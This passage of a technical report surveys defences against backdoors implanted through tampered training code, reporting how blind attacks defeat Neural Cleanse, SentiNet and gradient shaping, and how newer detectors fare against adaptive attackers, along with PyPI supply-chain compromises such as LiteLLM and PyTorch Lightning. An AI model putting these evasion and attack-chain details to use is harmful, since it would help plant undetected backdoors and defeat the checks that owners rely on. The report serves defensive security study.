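A dataset audit remains the natural defence against data poisoning, an attack that requires no access to the owner's software. A successful audit can also reduce the training needed to repair the model. Chen and colleagues removed a backdoor from their digit classifier by correcting the labels of the poisoned examples and training on those examples for 14 more passes, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

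An audited dataset also helps an owner trace the source of a known backdoor. If the backdoor survives retraining with clean code, the data are normally one possible source. An owner with good evidence that the data are clean can concentrate on the pretrained weights, the network's design and the compiler.

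## Checking the trained model and the running training job

A dataset audit cannot reveal tampered training code, so an owner has to examine the finished model or watch the training job. Most checks on finished models come from research on data poisoning, but they can also apply here because tampered code and poisoned data can leave the same backdoor in the weights.

### Searching the model for a small trigger

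Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, looks for a patch that makes the model give one particular answer on every picture. For each label $y^*$ in turn, it searches for the mask $m$ and pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\|m\|_1 + L\big(\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\ y^*\big)$$

over a set of ordinary pictures $x$. The first term is the size of the mask. The second is low when pictures with the patch get the label $y^*$.

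Every classifier has, for every label, a patch that makes it assign that label to other images. For example, a large enough picture of a sandal pasted over a coat will make the classifier label the image a sandal. In a clean model the patch usually has to be large. A backdoor lets a small patch produce one label, so the search finds a much smaller patch for that label than for the others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this is a search for the smallest adversarial patch and rests on an unstated assumption about how large such patches are in clean models.

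Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index to decide whether a mask is suspiciously small. The index is the distance between the mask's size and the median size, divided by 1.48 times the median of these distances across all labels. The factor of 1.48 makes the median distance comparable to a standard deviation. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) gives the usual rule of treating a model as backdoored if the index exceeds 2. If nine labels of the clothing classifier need masks spread evenly between 85 and 115 pixels, and "sandal" needs only 9, the index for "sandal" is about 6.4.

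This search doesn't cover semantic triggers, because it tries one fixed pattern in one fixed place. A racing stripe follows the shape of the car and looks different in every photograph. The search also assumes that the trigger always leads to the same label. The number reader's addition trigger turns 73 into 10 and 25 into 7, so no single label has the shortcut. If every label has a small trigger, none of them is an outlier. *Marksman Backdoor* describes an attack that lets the attacker pick any label at the moment of use, and Neural Cleanse missed it on every dataset.

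Neural Cleanse is unreliable even on simpler backdoors. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. It detected all 20 backdoored MNIST models, which had simple patch triggers, but only 53% to 70% of those trained on three other datasets, and it wrongly flagged 14% of the clean models. (The paper gives an overall detection rate of 45%, but its figures for the four datasets work out to about 58% overall.) *BadBone* (2026) attacks image models that other people adapt to new tasks, and Neural Cleanse classified all six of its backdoored models as clean.

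The search is also slow because it needs a separate optimisation for each label. Yu and colleagues put the time at more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

### Examining what the model looks at

SentiNet takes an input picture and finds the region that contributed most to the model's predicted label, using the gradients of that label's score with respect to one of the network's last layers. It then cuts out the region and pastes it onto other pictures. If the model gives them all the same label, the region is probably a trigger.

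SentiNet can be used without knowing what the trigger looks like, so it could in principle detect a trigger that is an object that happened to be in the scene. But it needs a picture that contains the trigger, so Wu and colleagues list it among defences for models already in use. An owner who has only clean pictures before release can't use it to find a backdoor. SentiNet also relies on the trigger occupying a region of the picture, so it is poorly suited to the rotations and blurs that Rance and colleagues used as triggers.

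### Limiting the influence of rare examples

Gradient shaping tries to keep the backdoor out of the model in the first place. It borrows its method from differential privacy and changes each gradient $g$ before the optimizer uses it:

$$g' = \operatorname{clip}(g, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The clip shortens any gradient longer than $S$, so a few unusual examples cannot move the weights far. The second term adds random noise, which tends to mask what those examples contribute.

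Gradient clipping relies on backdoored examples being rare. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of the data, a batch of 128 contains about one poisoned example, and clipping limits its influence. The blind attack adds its backdoor loss to every batch, so every gradient pushes the weights towards the backdoor, even after clipping, which shortens a gradient without changing its direction.

### How the three defences did against tampered loss code

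Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested all three defences on a ResNet18 that they fine-tuned on ImageNet with tampered loss code. The trigger was a pixel pattern and the attacker's label was "hen". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main accuracy | Fall in main accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 99.94 | 68.20 | 0.9 points |
| SentiNet | 99.97 | 68.76 | 0.3 points |
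| Gradient shaping | 99.15 | 66.01 | 0.0 points |

The attack defeated all of them. An attacker who controls the loss chooses what the model is optimised for, which can include passing a known test.

The last row understates how much accuracy gradient shaping loses. It shows a loss of zero because the baseline is a model trained with the same defence, whose accuracy was already down to 66%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The owner would lose about three points of accuracy and still get the backdoor. The same settings did stop an attacker who poisoned 1% of the dataset.

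Neural Cleanse and SentiNet both worked when the attack code was not designed to evade them. Neural Cleanse clearly found the small trigger, and SentiNet showed that the trigger strongly influenced the model's output. These checks are therefore still worth running against an attacker who has not planned for them. A blind attacker also has to choose how to evade detection before training starts and cannot revise a model already in service, so a detector invented later may catch the backdoor.

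Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments do not fully support their claim that a blind attack can evade any known defence. They list 18 defences but tested only three, training a separate model against each. They did not show that a single model can pass both Neural Cleanse and SentiNet. They make a good argument that the attacker can optimise against any published test, but each additional test adds another training objective, and the first two already reduced accuracy slightly.

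### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer on a given input. This includes any backdoor trigger below that size. The proof is about the finished weights, so tampered training code cannot invalidate it, but the owner needs clean software, including a clean random number generator, to produce it.

Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. In a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of Euclidean length 1. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 is a change of length only 0.28. A certificate for changes up to length 0.5 would therefore rule out the faint trigger but not the single-pixel one. A certificate for changes to a small number of pixels would cover the single-pixel trigger but not the faint one.

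Some small changes to an input should change the model's answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example that adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7. A model that gave the same answer after every change of that size would misread digits.

Certificates do not cover semantic or physical triggers. For example, a review that mentions Ed Wood is an ordinary input, not a slightly altered copy of a clean review that the model classifies correctly.

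### Detectors published in 2026

Newer detectors are faster and, by their own figures, much more accurate. Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, reads only the weights of the final layer. In a typical classifier, this layer gives class $i$ the score

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the picture. To give triggered pictures of every kind the label $t$, training has to raise their score for that class. It can do so by changing the weights $w_t$ or by raising the constant $b_t$, so the numbers for class $t$ tend to look different from those for other classes.

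The difference varies with the attack and the network. Sometimes the average weight rises, and sometimes only the spread of the weights or the constant term changes. DFBScanner therefore combines up to 62 statistics and compares the resulting pattern with the average pattern in clean models. It needs no images and takes about a millisecond.

On the 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner found 97.17% of the backdoors and flagged 0.95% of the clean models. On Yu and colleagues' full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it found 97.22% of the backdoors, but the false-alarm rate rose to 4.19%. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, an owner would investigate about 42 clean models for every backdoored one.

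Yu and colleagues' ten main attacks included one that alters the training code, the blind attack, which they describe as training pipeline manipulation. They pool its results with those of the other attacks, but the design of their collection implies that it accounts for 318 of the 4,320 backdoored models. Based on their detection rates for each type of network, DFBScanner found at least about 79% of those 318, even if as many of the missed models as possible came from the blind attack.

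That encouraging result comes from an easy version of the attack. Yu and colleagues built most of their models with the default settings of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, whose blind attack uses a fixed, visible patch. They separately tested attackers who prepare for DFBScanner. One kind of preparation reduced detection to 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on a traffic-sign dataset. Another reduced it to 11.7% and 2.5%, but also lowered main-task accuracy by two to three points and backdoor accuracy by eight to nine points.

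*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a related detector, HTell, which feeds random numbers into the model's final layer and checks whether one class gets an unusual share of the model's confidence. HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. The 21 attacks tested also include the blind attack, but the main results group the models by dataset, so they do not give a separate detection rate for it.

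Both detectors need reference models. Yu and colleagues tuned theirs on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored ones. As with shadow models, the owner has to train the clean ones with code he can trust.

Yu and colleagues also tried their method without a reference set, by looking for outliers in a collection of models. With three backdoored models for each combination of network and dataset, the method found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. This approach suits someone who downloads models from many sources. A company that trained all its models with the same tampered library would have no clean majority to compare a backdoored model against.

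The wider literature gives little reason to expect other detectors to do better. *SoK* found that attackers who adapt to the defence had been considered for only about 58% of the 183 defences it reviewed. Over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet. *SoK* also ran its own tests with five attacks, none of which alters training code. On ImageNet, only Metasift suppressed the backdoors without ruining the model. Metasift cleans the dataset before training, so it does not help against tampered code.

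### The trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the training job while it runs. A backdoor loss can change the weights only if the framework can backpropagate from it, so the framework must record the operations that compute that loss in the computational graph, where a checker can find them.

When an ordinary ResNet18 is trained, the computational graph has one path, from a batch of images through the network's layers to a single loss. The blind attack adds a second path, from images containing the trigger through the same weights to a second loss, and combines the two losses in a weighted sum. Each further loss adds another path.

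The defence has three steps. First, an expert builds the graph for the genuine code and checks that every operation belongs there. The expert then saves and signs the graph, and the publisher distributes it with the model's code. Finally, during training, a checker compares the graph behind the current loss with the signed one and requires an exact match.

The checker has to do this at every iteration, because a short attack can be enough to implant a backdoor. In the ImageNet run where the attack covered the last 1,000 of 1.8 million batches, a check every 10,000 batches would have had only about a one in ten chance of falling during the attack. The comparison also has to cover the whole graph, not just the number of loss functions in it.

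This gives the defence an advantage over tests that run before training. If the attack code is inactive when the expert records the graph, the expert signs the clean version, and the job fails the comparison as soon as the attack starts.

The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss computation, not the optimizer or the hyperparameters, and that he cannot tamper with the signed graph. The second assumption must also cover the program that compares the graphs, which needs the same protection from tampered code as a data logger does.

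Under these assumptions, an attacker would have to update the model without changing the graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to do this while preserving accuracy on the main task.

Most of the other attacks in this report break the first assumption. The graph records which operations ran, but not the numbers that went through them. If a tampered augmentation routine rotates a picture of a coat and labels it as a sandal, the picture still passes through the same layers to the same loss. A loader that chooses the order of batches also leaves the graph unchanged. Its surrogate model has a separate graph that does not lead to the victim's loss. Rigged dropout can change which units are off while the graph still records a dropout operation, although a rewritten dropout layer might show up as different operations.

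An exact match may also be hard to maintain. Some networks skip layers at random or send different inputs through different parts, so they have no single correct graph. An update to the framework can replace one operation with an equivalent one, and somebody has to check and sign the new graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype and used it to compare the graphs of a clean and a backdoored ResNet18, but they did not measure its false alarm rate or overhead.

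### Testing loss code against known answers

A simpler check is to run the loss code on fixed inputs with a fixed model and compare the result with the correct loss. In the earlier clothing example, the correct loss was about 0.11 and the tampered code returned about 3.5, a difference that an ordinary automated test would catch.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined the tests in fairseq, transformers and fast.ai and found that they checked only the shape of the loss, meaning whether the code returned a single number or a list of a certain length. A loss of 0.11 and a loss of 3.5 would both pass. Their tampered version of transformers passed all of the library's unit tests. These findings date from 2021, and the tests may have changed since.

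Testing values is harder than testing shapes because the results of calculations on graphics cards can vary slightly between runs or machines. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite this as an obstacle, but a test can allow for small differences. Rounding normally changes only the last few digits of a loss, whereas adding a backdoor loss can make the total several times larger. A model known to be clean works well for this test because it hasn't learned the backdoor, so its backdoor loss is high.

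The test should also compare gradients, because they determine how the weights change. A common check is to move one weight slightly and see whether the loss changes by the amount predicted from the gradient. Tampered code passes this check because its gradient is correct for the tampered loss, so the expected values have to come from a separate implementation that the tester trusts.

A test against a trusted implementation covers only the conditions under which it runs. The ImageNet attack code activated only when the loss fell below 2, so a test would have caught it on a trained model with a loss below 2 but not on an untrained model, whose loss is far higher. Repeating the test during the job with the current weights covers more of these conditions, but it requires running the trusted implementation alongside the one used for training.

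Loss tests don't cover the data loader or the augmentation code, which need their own tests. A developer can pass a labelled picture through a rotation routine many times and confirm that its label never changes. This test would soon have exposed the false labels in Rance and colleagues' simplest attack. Their attack that steers AugMix's parameters would be much harder to test for, because it leaves the labels correct.

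### Watching time and memory

The blind attack's extra passes through the model slow training steps and raise memory use, so an owner who knew the normal figures could notice the attack.

Owners rarely know how much time and memory a training job should normally use. Both depend on the hardware, the batch size and many other settings. A job that runs out of memory may just have too large a batch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that many popular frameworks have no published baselines, and conclude that monitoring can detect attacks only on models with stable, known baselines for a range of configurations.

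In a long job, the earlier steps can partly serve as a baseline for the later ones. An attack on only the last 1,000 batches of the ImageNet run hardly changes the total time, but a log of step times would show 1,000 slow steps in a row after nearly 1.8 million normal ones. An engineer would still have to rule out ordinary causes, such as slow storage or another job on the same machine. If the attack starts with the first batch, as it can in fine-tuning, the log contains no normal steps for comparison.

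Monitoring is more likely to detect attacks that train a surrogate throughout the run. It has almost no chance of detecting code that attaches false labels to rotated pictures, or Song and colleagues' penalty on the signs of the weights, because neither attack needs an extra pass through the model.

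## How tampered code reaches a training job

To tamper with training, an attacker must get code onto the machine that runs the training job. Most training code comes from outside the organisation that uses it, and between 2022 and 2026 attackers repeatedly got malicious code into packages that machine learning teams install. In almost all of the cases below, the code stole credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems), and in one it mined cryptocurrency. None of the published accounts describes a change to a loss function, a data loader or any other part of training, so none of these incidents is a confirmed case of a model backdoored through altered training code.

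### How outside code gets in

A training script written in Python usually begins by importing packages that the team downloaded from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish. Each package lists the other packages it needs, called its dependencies. The installer downloads those too, along with their dependencies, so a team runs a lot of code it never chose. Unless someone has fixed the exact version of every package, the installer normally installs the newest version, so the same command can bring in different code from one day to the next.

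An attacker can publish a package under a name that people or installers confuse with the name of a real package. They can also steal a maintainer's login or publishing token and upload a new version of a package that people already use. Or they can break into the build system, the automated service that turns a project's source code into the published package.

Teams also copy code directly from other people's repositories, particularly code for published research models. A copy is unaffected by later attacks on the original, but it also doesn't receive later fixes. None of the incidents below began with a team copying a malicious training repository, although in one, a build system fetched its source code from a lookalike repository.

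Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with misspelled names. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes attackers who instead put malware into packages that are already widely used. The malware steals publishing tokens from developers who install it, and the attackers use those tokens to compromise more packages.

### A confusable name

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which offer new features before the next stable release, depended on torchtriton, a package that compiles code for graphics cards. PyTorch distributed torchtriton from its own package index, and somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The standard installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence, so people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package, although they had typed everything correctly and nobody had broken into PyTorch's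 accounts.

The package contained a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and uploaded them. The program ran only if a script explicitly imported the compiler, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable builds were safe. PyTorch switched to a dependency with a new name and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could do the same thing again. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the person behind the package denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

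Because training jobs run the code that torchtriton compiles, an attacker in this position could in principle have changed their calculations.

### Stolen publishing credentials

The incident closest to a training-code attack involved PyTorch Lightning, a framework that supplies the training loop so users only have to write the model and the loss. Hopper (2026), who writes about Python tools, puts the framework's downloads at 311,000 a day.

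On 30 April 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Lightning 13 minutes apart. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that importing the package started a hidden program. The program collected credentials for GitHub and the main cloud providers, used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other projects, and tried to download a second program from the attacker's servers.

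The attacker probably bypassed Lightning's build system. Snyk, a security company, found no source release or build run for the second version, and considers a stolen long-lived publishing token the simplest explanation. Lightning AI, which maintains the framework, was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May. The advisory is also listed in OSV, a public vulnerability database, as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026).

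Five weeks before the Lightning incident, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the uploads to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build system. Attackers had compromised Trivy, which exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the incident to a campaign that started with Trivy on 19 March and moved through a registry of JavaScript packages and a second security scanner. The campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March and telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March.

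Users of LiteLLM could do little about a scanner in someone else's build system. Some may not have known they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and similar tools can install it as a dependency.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, was compromised next, on 17 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), PyPI quarantined one malicious version, but the attacker promptly uploaded another and so still had access to the publishing account. The framework kept working normally. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, a Finnish report, adds that Microsoft closed the source repository as a precaution and at the end of November could not say when it would reopen.

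### Compromised build systems

An attacker can publish a package directly with a stolen token, or through the project's own release pipeline by taking control of the build system.

In December 2024, four releases of Ultralytics, a library for training and running object detectors, contained malicious code. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker tampered with the build system's cache, which stores files for reuse between builds. The official release process then put malicious code into the first two releases. The attacker published the other two with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked and that the build system could still read. A review of only the project's source code could have missed all four. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, identify the payload as XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency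 on the victim's hardware.

In April 2026, an attacker used the release process of elementary-data, a package that monitors data quality in company databases, to publish a malicious version. Sharma (2026), in *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, attributes the attack to script injection, in which a build system treats text from an outsider as part of a command. OSV's *MAL-2026-3083* (2026) adds that the attacker probably gained remote control of the build environment.

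Snyk's *Malicious Release of elementary-data PyPI Package Steals Cloud Credentials from Data Engineers* (2026) lists data warehouse logins among the stolen credentials. Anyone holding a login with write access could poison a training set stored in the warehouse.

The second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, combined stolen credentials, a compromised build system and a lookalike repository. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account, which corrects some of its earlier updates.

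In May, somebody at the company accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for coding agents. Colleagues noticed quickly and overwrote the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token with control over all the company's repositories. He used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM's source from a different repository. He could not get this change approved, so he used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change himself. On 21 October, he started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

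Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the substitute repository belonged to an account called Berri-AI, while the genuine one belongs to BerriAI. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company had strengthened its release process after the March attack and that the malicious packages were signed. The official source code for that version did not contain the malware.

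### How many people installed the malicious versions

PyPI or the projects removed most of the malicious versions within hours. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives times for three of the four Ultralytics releases, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* gives them for both Agent Framework releases.

| Package | Date | Time available | Payload | Source for the time |
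|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | 25–30 December 2022 | About five days | Uploaded files and SSH keys | PyTorch |
| Ultralytics | 4–7 December 2024 | About 12 hours, 1 hour and 8 hours for three releases | Mined cryptocurrency | Snyk |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Stole credentials | PyPI |
| elementary-data | 24–25 April 2026 | 11 hours 25 minutes | Stole credentials | OSV |
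| PyTorch Lightning | 30 April 2026 | At least 18 minutes | Stole credentials and spread to other projects | Hopper |
| LiteLLM | 21 October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Stole credentials and loaded remote-control tools | Help Net Security |
| Agent Framework | 17 November 2026 | 31 minutes and about 8 minutes | Stole credentials and requested new ones | TechRadar |

A short exposure can still affect many machines. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March. The package is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates from that rate that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version automatically.

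LiteLLM says the March versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible given the download count, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions combined. In its own notice, LiteLLM also warns anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours.

Nobody has published a download count for the October release. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week by then, or about 237,000 in an average 1 hour 44 minutes. If the newest version made up the same share of installations as in March, the malicious release was installed roughly 95,000 to 119,000 times.

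TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads of Agent Framework, based on the package's average rate. That matches the number expected during the 31 minutes the first release was available, and including the second release would raise it to almost 190. Both figures are probably too high because some users had pinned an older version.

These are counts of downloads, not of organisations or training jobs. Automated build systems often install the same package many times a day, and most machines that install LiteLLM are probably not training a model.

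Removing a package from PyPI does not remove it from machines that already have it. A training run that installed a malicious version would keep using it until the run ended or somebody intervened. The Lightning advisory tells users to replace their credentials, rebuild affected systems and go back to version 2.6.1. If the payload had been a tampered loss computation, those steps would not have removed the backdoor from any model trained with the malicious version.

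### Which of these packages take part in training

Of the packages in the table, only torchtriton, Ultralytics and PyTorch Lightning are training code. LiteLLM sends requests to finished models, Agent Framework builds applications around them, and elementary-data monitors stored data. LiteLLM's *Security Update* of May 2026 lists the official Python client for Mistral's models among the packages compromised that month, and that client also calls finished models. An attacker who changed how one of these four tools worked would not affect any model's training.

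The separation is weaker in practice because many teams install all their tools in one Python environment. Python runs certain files in an environment every time it starts. One of the March versions of LiteLLM, the October version and both malicious versions of Agent Framework used this feature, so their code ran even in programs that never imported the package. If a training job shared an environment with one of them, the malicious code ran in the same process as the job's loss computation and data loader. A serving tool can therefore give an attacker access to training, although these payloads did not use that access.

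PyTorch Lightning gave the attacker the most direct access to training, since its own code runs the training loop. This made it very well suited to planting backdoors in other people's models, but the analyses describe only theft and further spread.

Some direct evidence indicates that the malicious Lightning release did not tamper with training. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* compared version 2.6.3 with the last clean version, published three months earlier. Apart from the payload, 28 files had changed, including some of the framework's training internals. Safety judged these changes to be legitimate work that the attacker had copied from the project's development branch. This is better evidence than the absence of user complaints, but it relies on the development branch being clean. Such a comparison exposes code added to a package after the source has been reviewed,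 but not a malicious change that the maintainers accepted into the source.

### Why the known payloads steal credentials

One explanation is that a stolen cloud key is useful within minutes, while a backdoor is useless until the victim has trained and deployed a model and the attacker has some way to benefit from it. Malicious packages are also usually removed within hours, so few training jobs are likely to start while they are available.

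The behaviour of LiteLLM's October attacker fits this explanation. He controlled all the company's repositories for 11 days before publishing the malicious release. According to Wang, he searched the company's other systems mainly for language model access tokens, which he could use or sell immediately.

Another possibility is that attackers have tampered with training code and nobody has noticed. Security companies find malicious packages partly by looking for suspicious behaviour. Sonatype recommends watching for packages that unexpectedly start other programs, connect to the network when imported or contain large scrambled files. The Lightning malware had all of these traits, and Socket, another security company, flagged it 18 minutes after upload. A tampered loss computation needs none of these traits, because it only does arithmetic inside a training job, as the genuine code does.

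The known incidents are a biased sample because they include only detected attacks. The less likely a backdoor of this kind is to be discovered, the less the lack of a known case proves. Suppose five models had been backdoored in this way, and each had a 10% chance of being discovered and made public. The chance that none of the five would be public is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. With a 90% chance of discovery, it would be one in 100,000. The true chance of discovery is unknown, but the weaknesses of dataset audits and model tests suggest that it is closer to 10% than to 90%.

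Judging by the known payloads, attackers who compromise popular public packages want credentials and accept that somebody will soon notice. An attacker who wanted a backdoor in one company's model would have little reason to behave like this. A public package with thousands of users attracts attention from security researchers, whereas private training code may have only a few readers.

Attackers could also use stolen credentials to reach that private code. Help Net Security reports that researchers linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March LiteLLM attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Anyone with a working credential for a company's code repository could try to change its training code without touching a public package. The accounts of these incidents contain no evidence that anyone did.

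### Coding agents and human review

LiteLLM's internal platform let AI coding agents submit pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody has to approve before they become part of the project. To give the agents the access they needed, the company gave the platform the token of the person who owned its GitHub organisation, rather than a separate account with narrow permissions. Anyone who broke into the platform could then do anything the owner could, including changing how the company built and published its software.

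Human review delayed this attack but did not prevent it. The attacker could not get his change to the release system approved, so he had to switch off the restrictions on that repository first. The release then needed one person to start it and another to approve it, but he held both people's tokens. Approval normally required a special account tied to a device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish bug fixes more often. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

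Code review takes time, and a team that wants to publish more often is tempted to shorten it. Coding agents could increase that temptation because they can write changes faster than people can read them. A reviewer with two hours a day can spend 12 minutes on each of ten changes, but only three minutes on each of 40.

Less review time would probably help an attacker who tampers with training code more than one who steals credentials. Automated scanners can catch many credential stealers by their behaviour, even if nobody reads the code, but to recognise a tampered loss computation, a reviewer has to understand what the code is supposed to calculate.

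More time does not help reviewers if they cannot read the code. PyPI advises projects not to accept compiled programs or archives from contributors, citing the backdoor in the compression tool xz-utils. The malicious code was in a binary archive that reviewers could not easily inspect. Machine learning projects cannot always follow this advice because they often include large binary files, such as pretrained weights and saved test data. An attacker could hide triggered examples in such a file for the synthesizer to load, and a reviewer who read every line of source code would still not see them.

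## Securing training software and proving which code ran

Most organisations use tools that check where software came from and whether anyone changed it on the way. These tools make it harder to get tampered code into a training job. Researchers have also developed ways to prove what happened during the training run. Neither approach shows that the approved code computes the right loss.

### What ordinary software checks establish

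| Check | What a pass establishes | Malicious code that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | The package is the exact file the team recorded earlier | Code that was already in that file |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account signed the file, and nobody has changed it since | Code signed with a stolen key or account |
| Trusted Publishing | The upload came from a named project's build system | Code added to the source or during the build |
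| Build provenance | A certain build system made the package, usually from a certain version of the source | Code in that source |
| Reproducible build | The package matches its source | Code in that source |
| Bill of materials | The supplier says it used these components | Code in any listed component |

To pin a package, a team records its exact version and a hash of its file, and pip then refuses to install anything else. A team that had pinned LiteLLM before March 2026 would not have received the malicious versions automatically. But teams have to update their packages eventually, and a team that updates while a malicious release is available records the hash of a malicious file. Waiting a week before adopting a new release would have avoided all the malicious packages described earlier, because none stayed available that long. Waiting would not help against a tampered loss computation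 that nobody notices.

Long-lived signing keys and publishing tokens are attractive to thieves. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the keys with certificates that expire within minutes. It also records every signature in a public log, where maintainers can look for signatures they did not make. With Trusted Publishing, a project's build system proves its identity to PyPI and receives a short-lived upload token. A project that also revokes its old tokens no longer has the kind that the Lightning attacker probably stole. Trusted Publishing does not stop an attacker who takes over the build system, as happened to elementary-data.

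Build provenance is a record of how a package was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, grades how far users can rely on that record. Its first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the project's own build steps.

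In the October attack on LiteLLM, the build used source code from a lookalike repository. If the provenance record had listed everything the build fetched, it would have included that repository, and an automatic check could have rejected the package. A record naming only the repository whose release process ran would have looked correct.

With a reproducible build, anyone can build the package from its source and get the same bytes. This exposes code that a compromised build system added, such as the malware in the first two infected Ultralytics releases.

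All six checks concern the route from the source code to the user. If a maintainer of a training library accepts a change that adds a backdoor loss, the next release will still have a valid hash, a genuine signature and accurate provenance, and anyone who rebuilds it will get the same file. Only someone who understands what the loss should be can find the backdoor.

### Bills of materials and official guidance

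A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including the components inside those components. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaced the US list from 2021. The new list applies to software in general, so it can cover a training library.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI systems in May 2026 with a voluntary list of minimum elements. The list has seven groups of entries, including models, datasets and infrastructure. The entries for a model include its training properties and a hash of its weights. The model's description can include, for example, the packages, libraries and development frameworks the model depends on.

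After the Lightning incident, an owner with such a list could have searched it for models trained with version 2.6.3 and retrained them if the payload had been a tampered loss. But the list helps only after somebody has discovered that a component is malicious.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries published broader guidance on AI supply chains, which they updated in March 2026. The guidance lists software as one part of the supply chain, alongside data, models, infrastructure and outside services. Its sections on data and models attribute backdoors to malicious changes to one or the other, and do not describe a backdoor produced by altered training code running on clean data. An American-led information sheet from May 2025 is narrower and covers the data used to train and operate AI systems, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases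 best practices for AI data security*.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers control of the source code, but only for predictive AI. An organisation could follow all the advice on data and models and still train with tampered code.

Some of the Australian-led advice is also of limited use against this attack. The guidance suggests training several models on different datasets and comparing their outputs, but if the models share the tampered code, this fails for the same reason as shadow models. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which users build the model from its components and verify it with a checksum. This requires two training runs to produce exactly the same weights, which ordinary training on different hardware does not do.

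### Proofs from a training log

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that tolerates small differences in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer keeps a log of the model's weights at various points, the examples used between them, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the optimizer and the choice of loss. A verifier then repeats some of the steps. If $g$ is the training procedure, $\theta_i$ the logged weights and $x_i$ the logged examples, a step passes when

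$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\ g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\epsilon$ is the largest mismatch the verifier accepts.

The tolerance is the main weakness. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several attacks that exploit it to forge acceptable logs. The papers it cites include *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

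Tampered code could also exploit the verifier's tolerance for small mismatches. Suppose an honest step moves the weights by a distance of 1, and the verifier accepts mismatches of up to 0.01 at each step. Over 100,000 steps, the code could push the weights by a total of up to 1,000 in a direction the attacker chooses, although ordinary training would undo some of that push. Nobody appears to have tested whether such small pushes can implant a backdoor.

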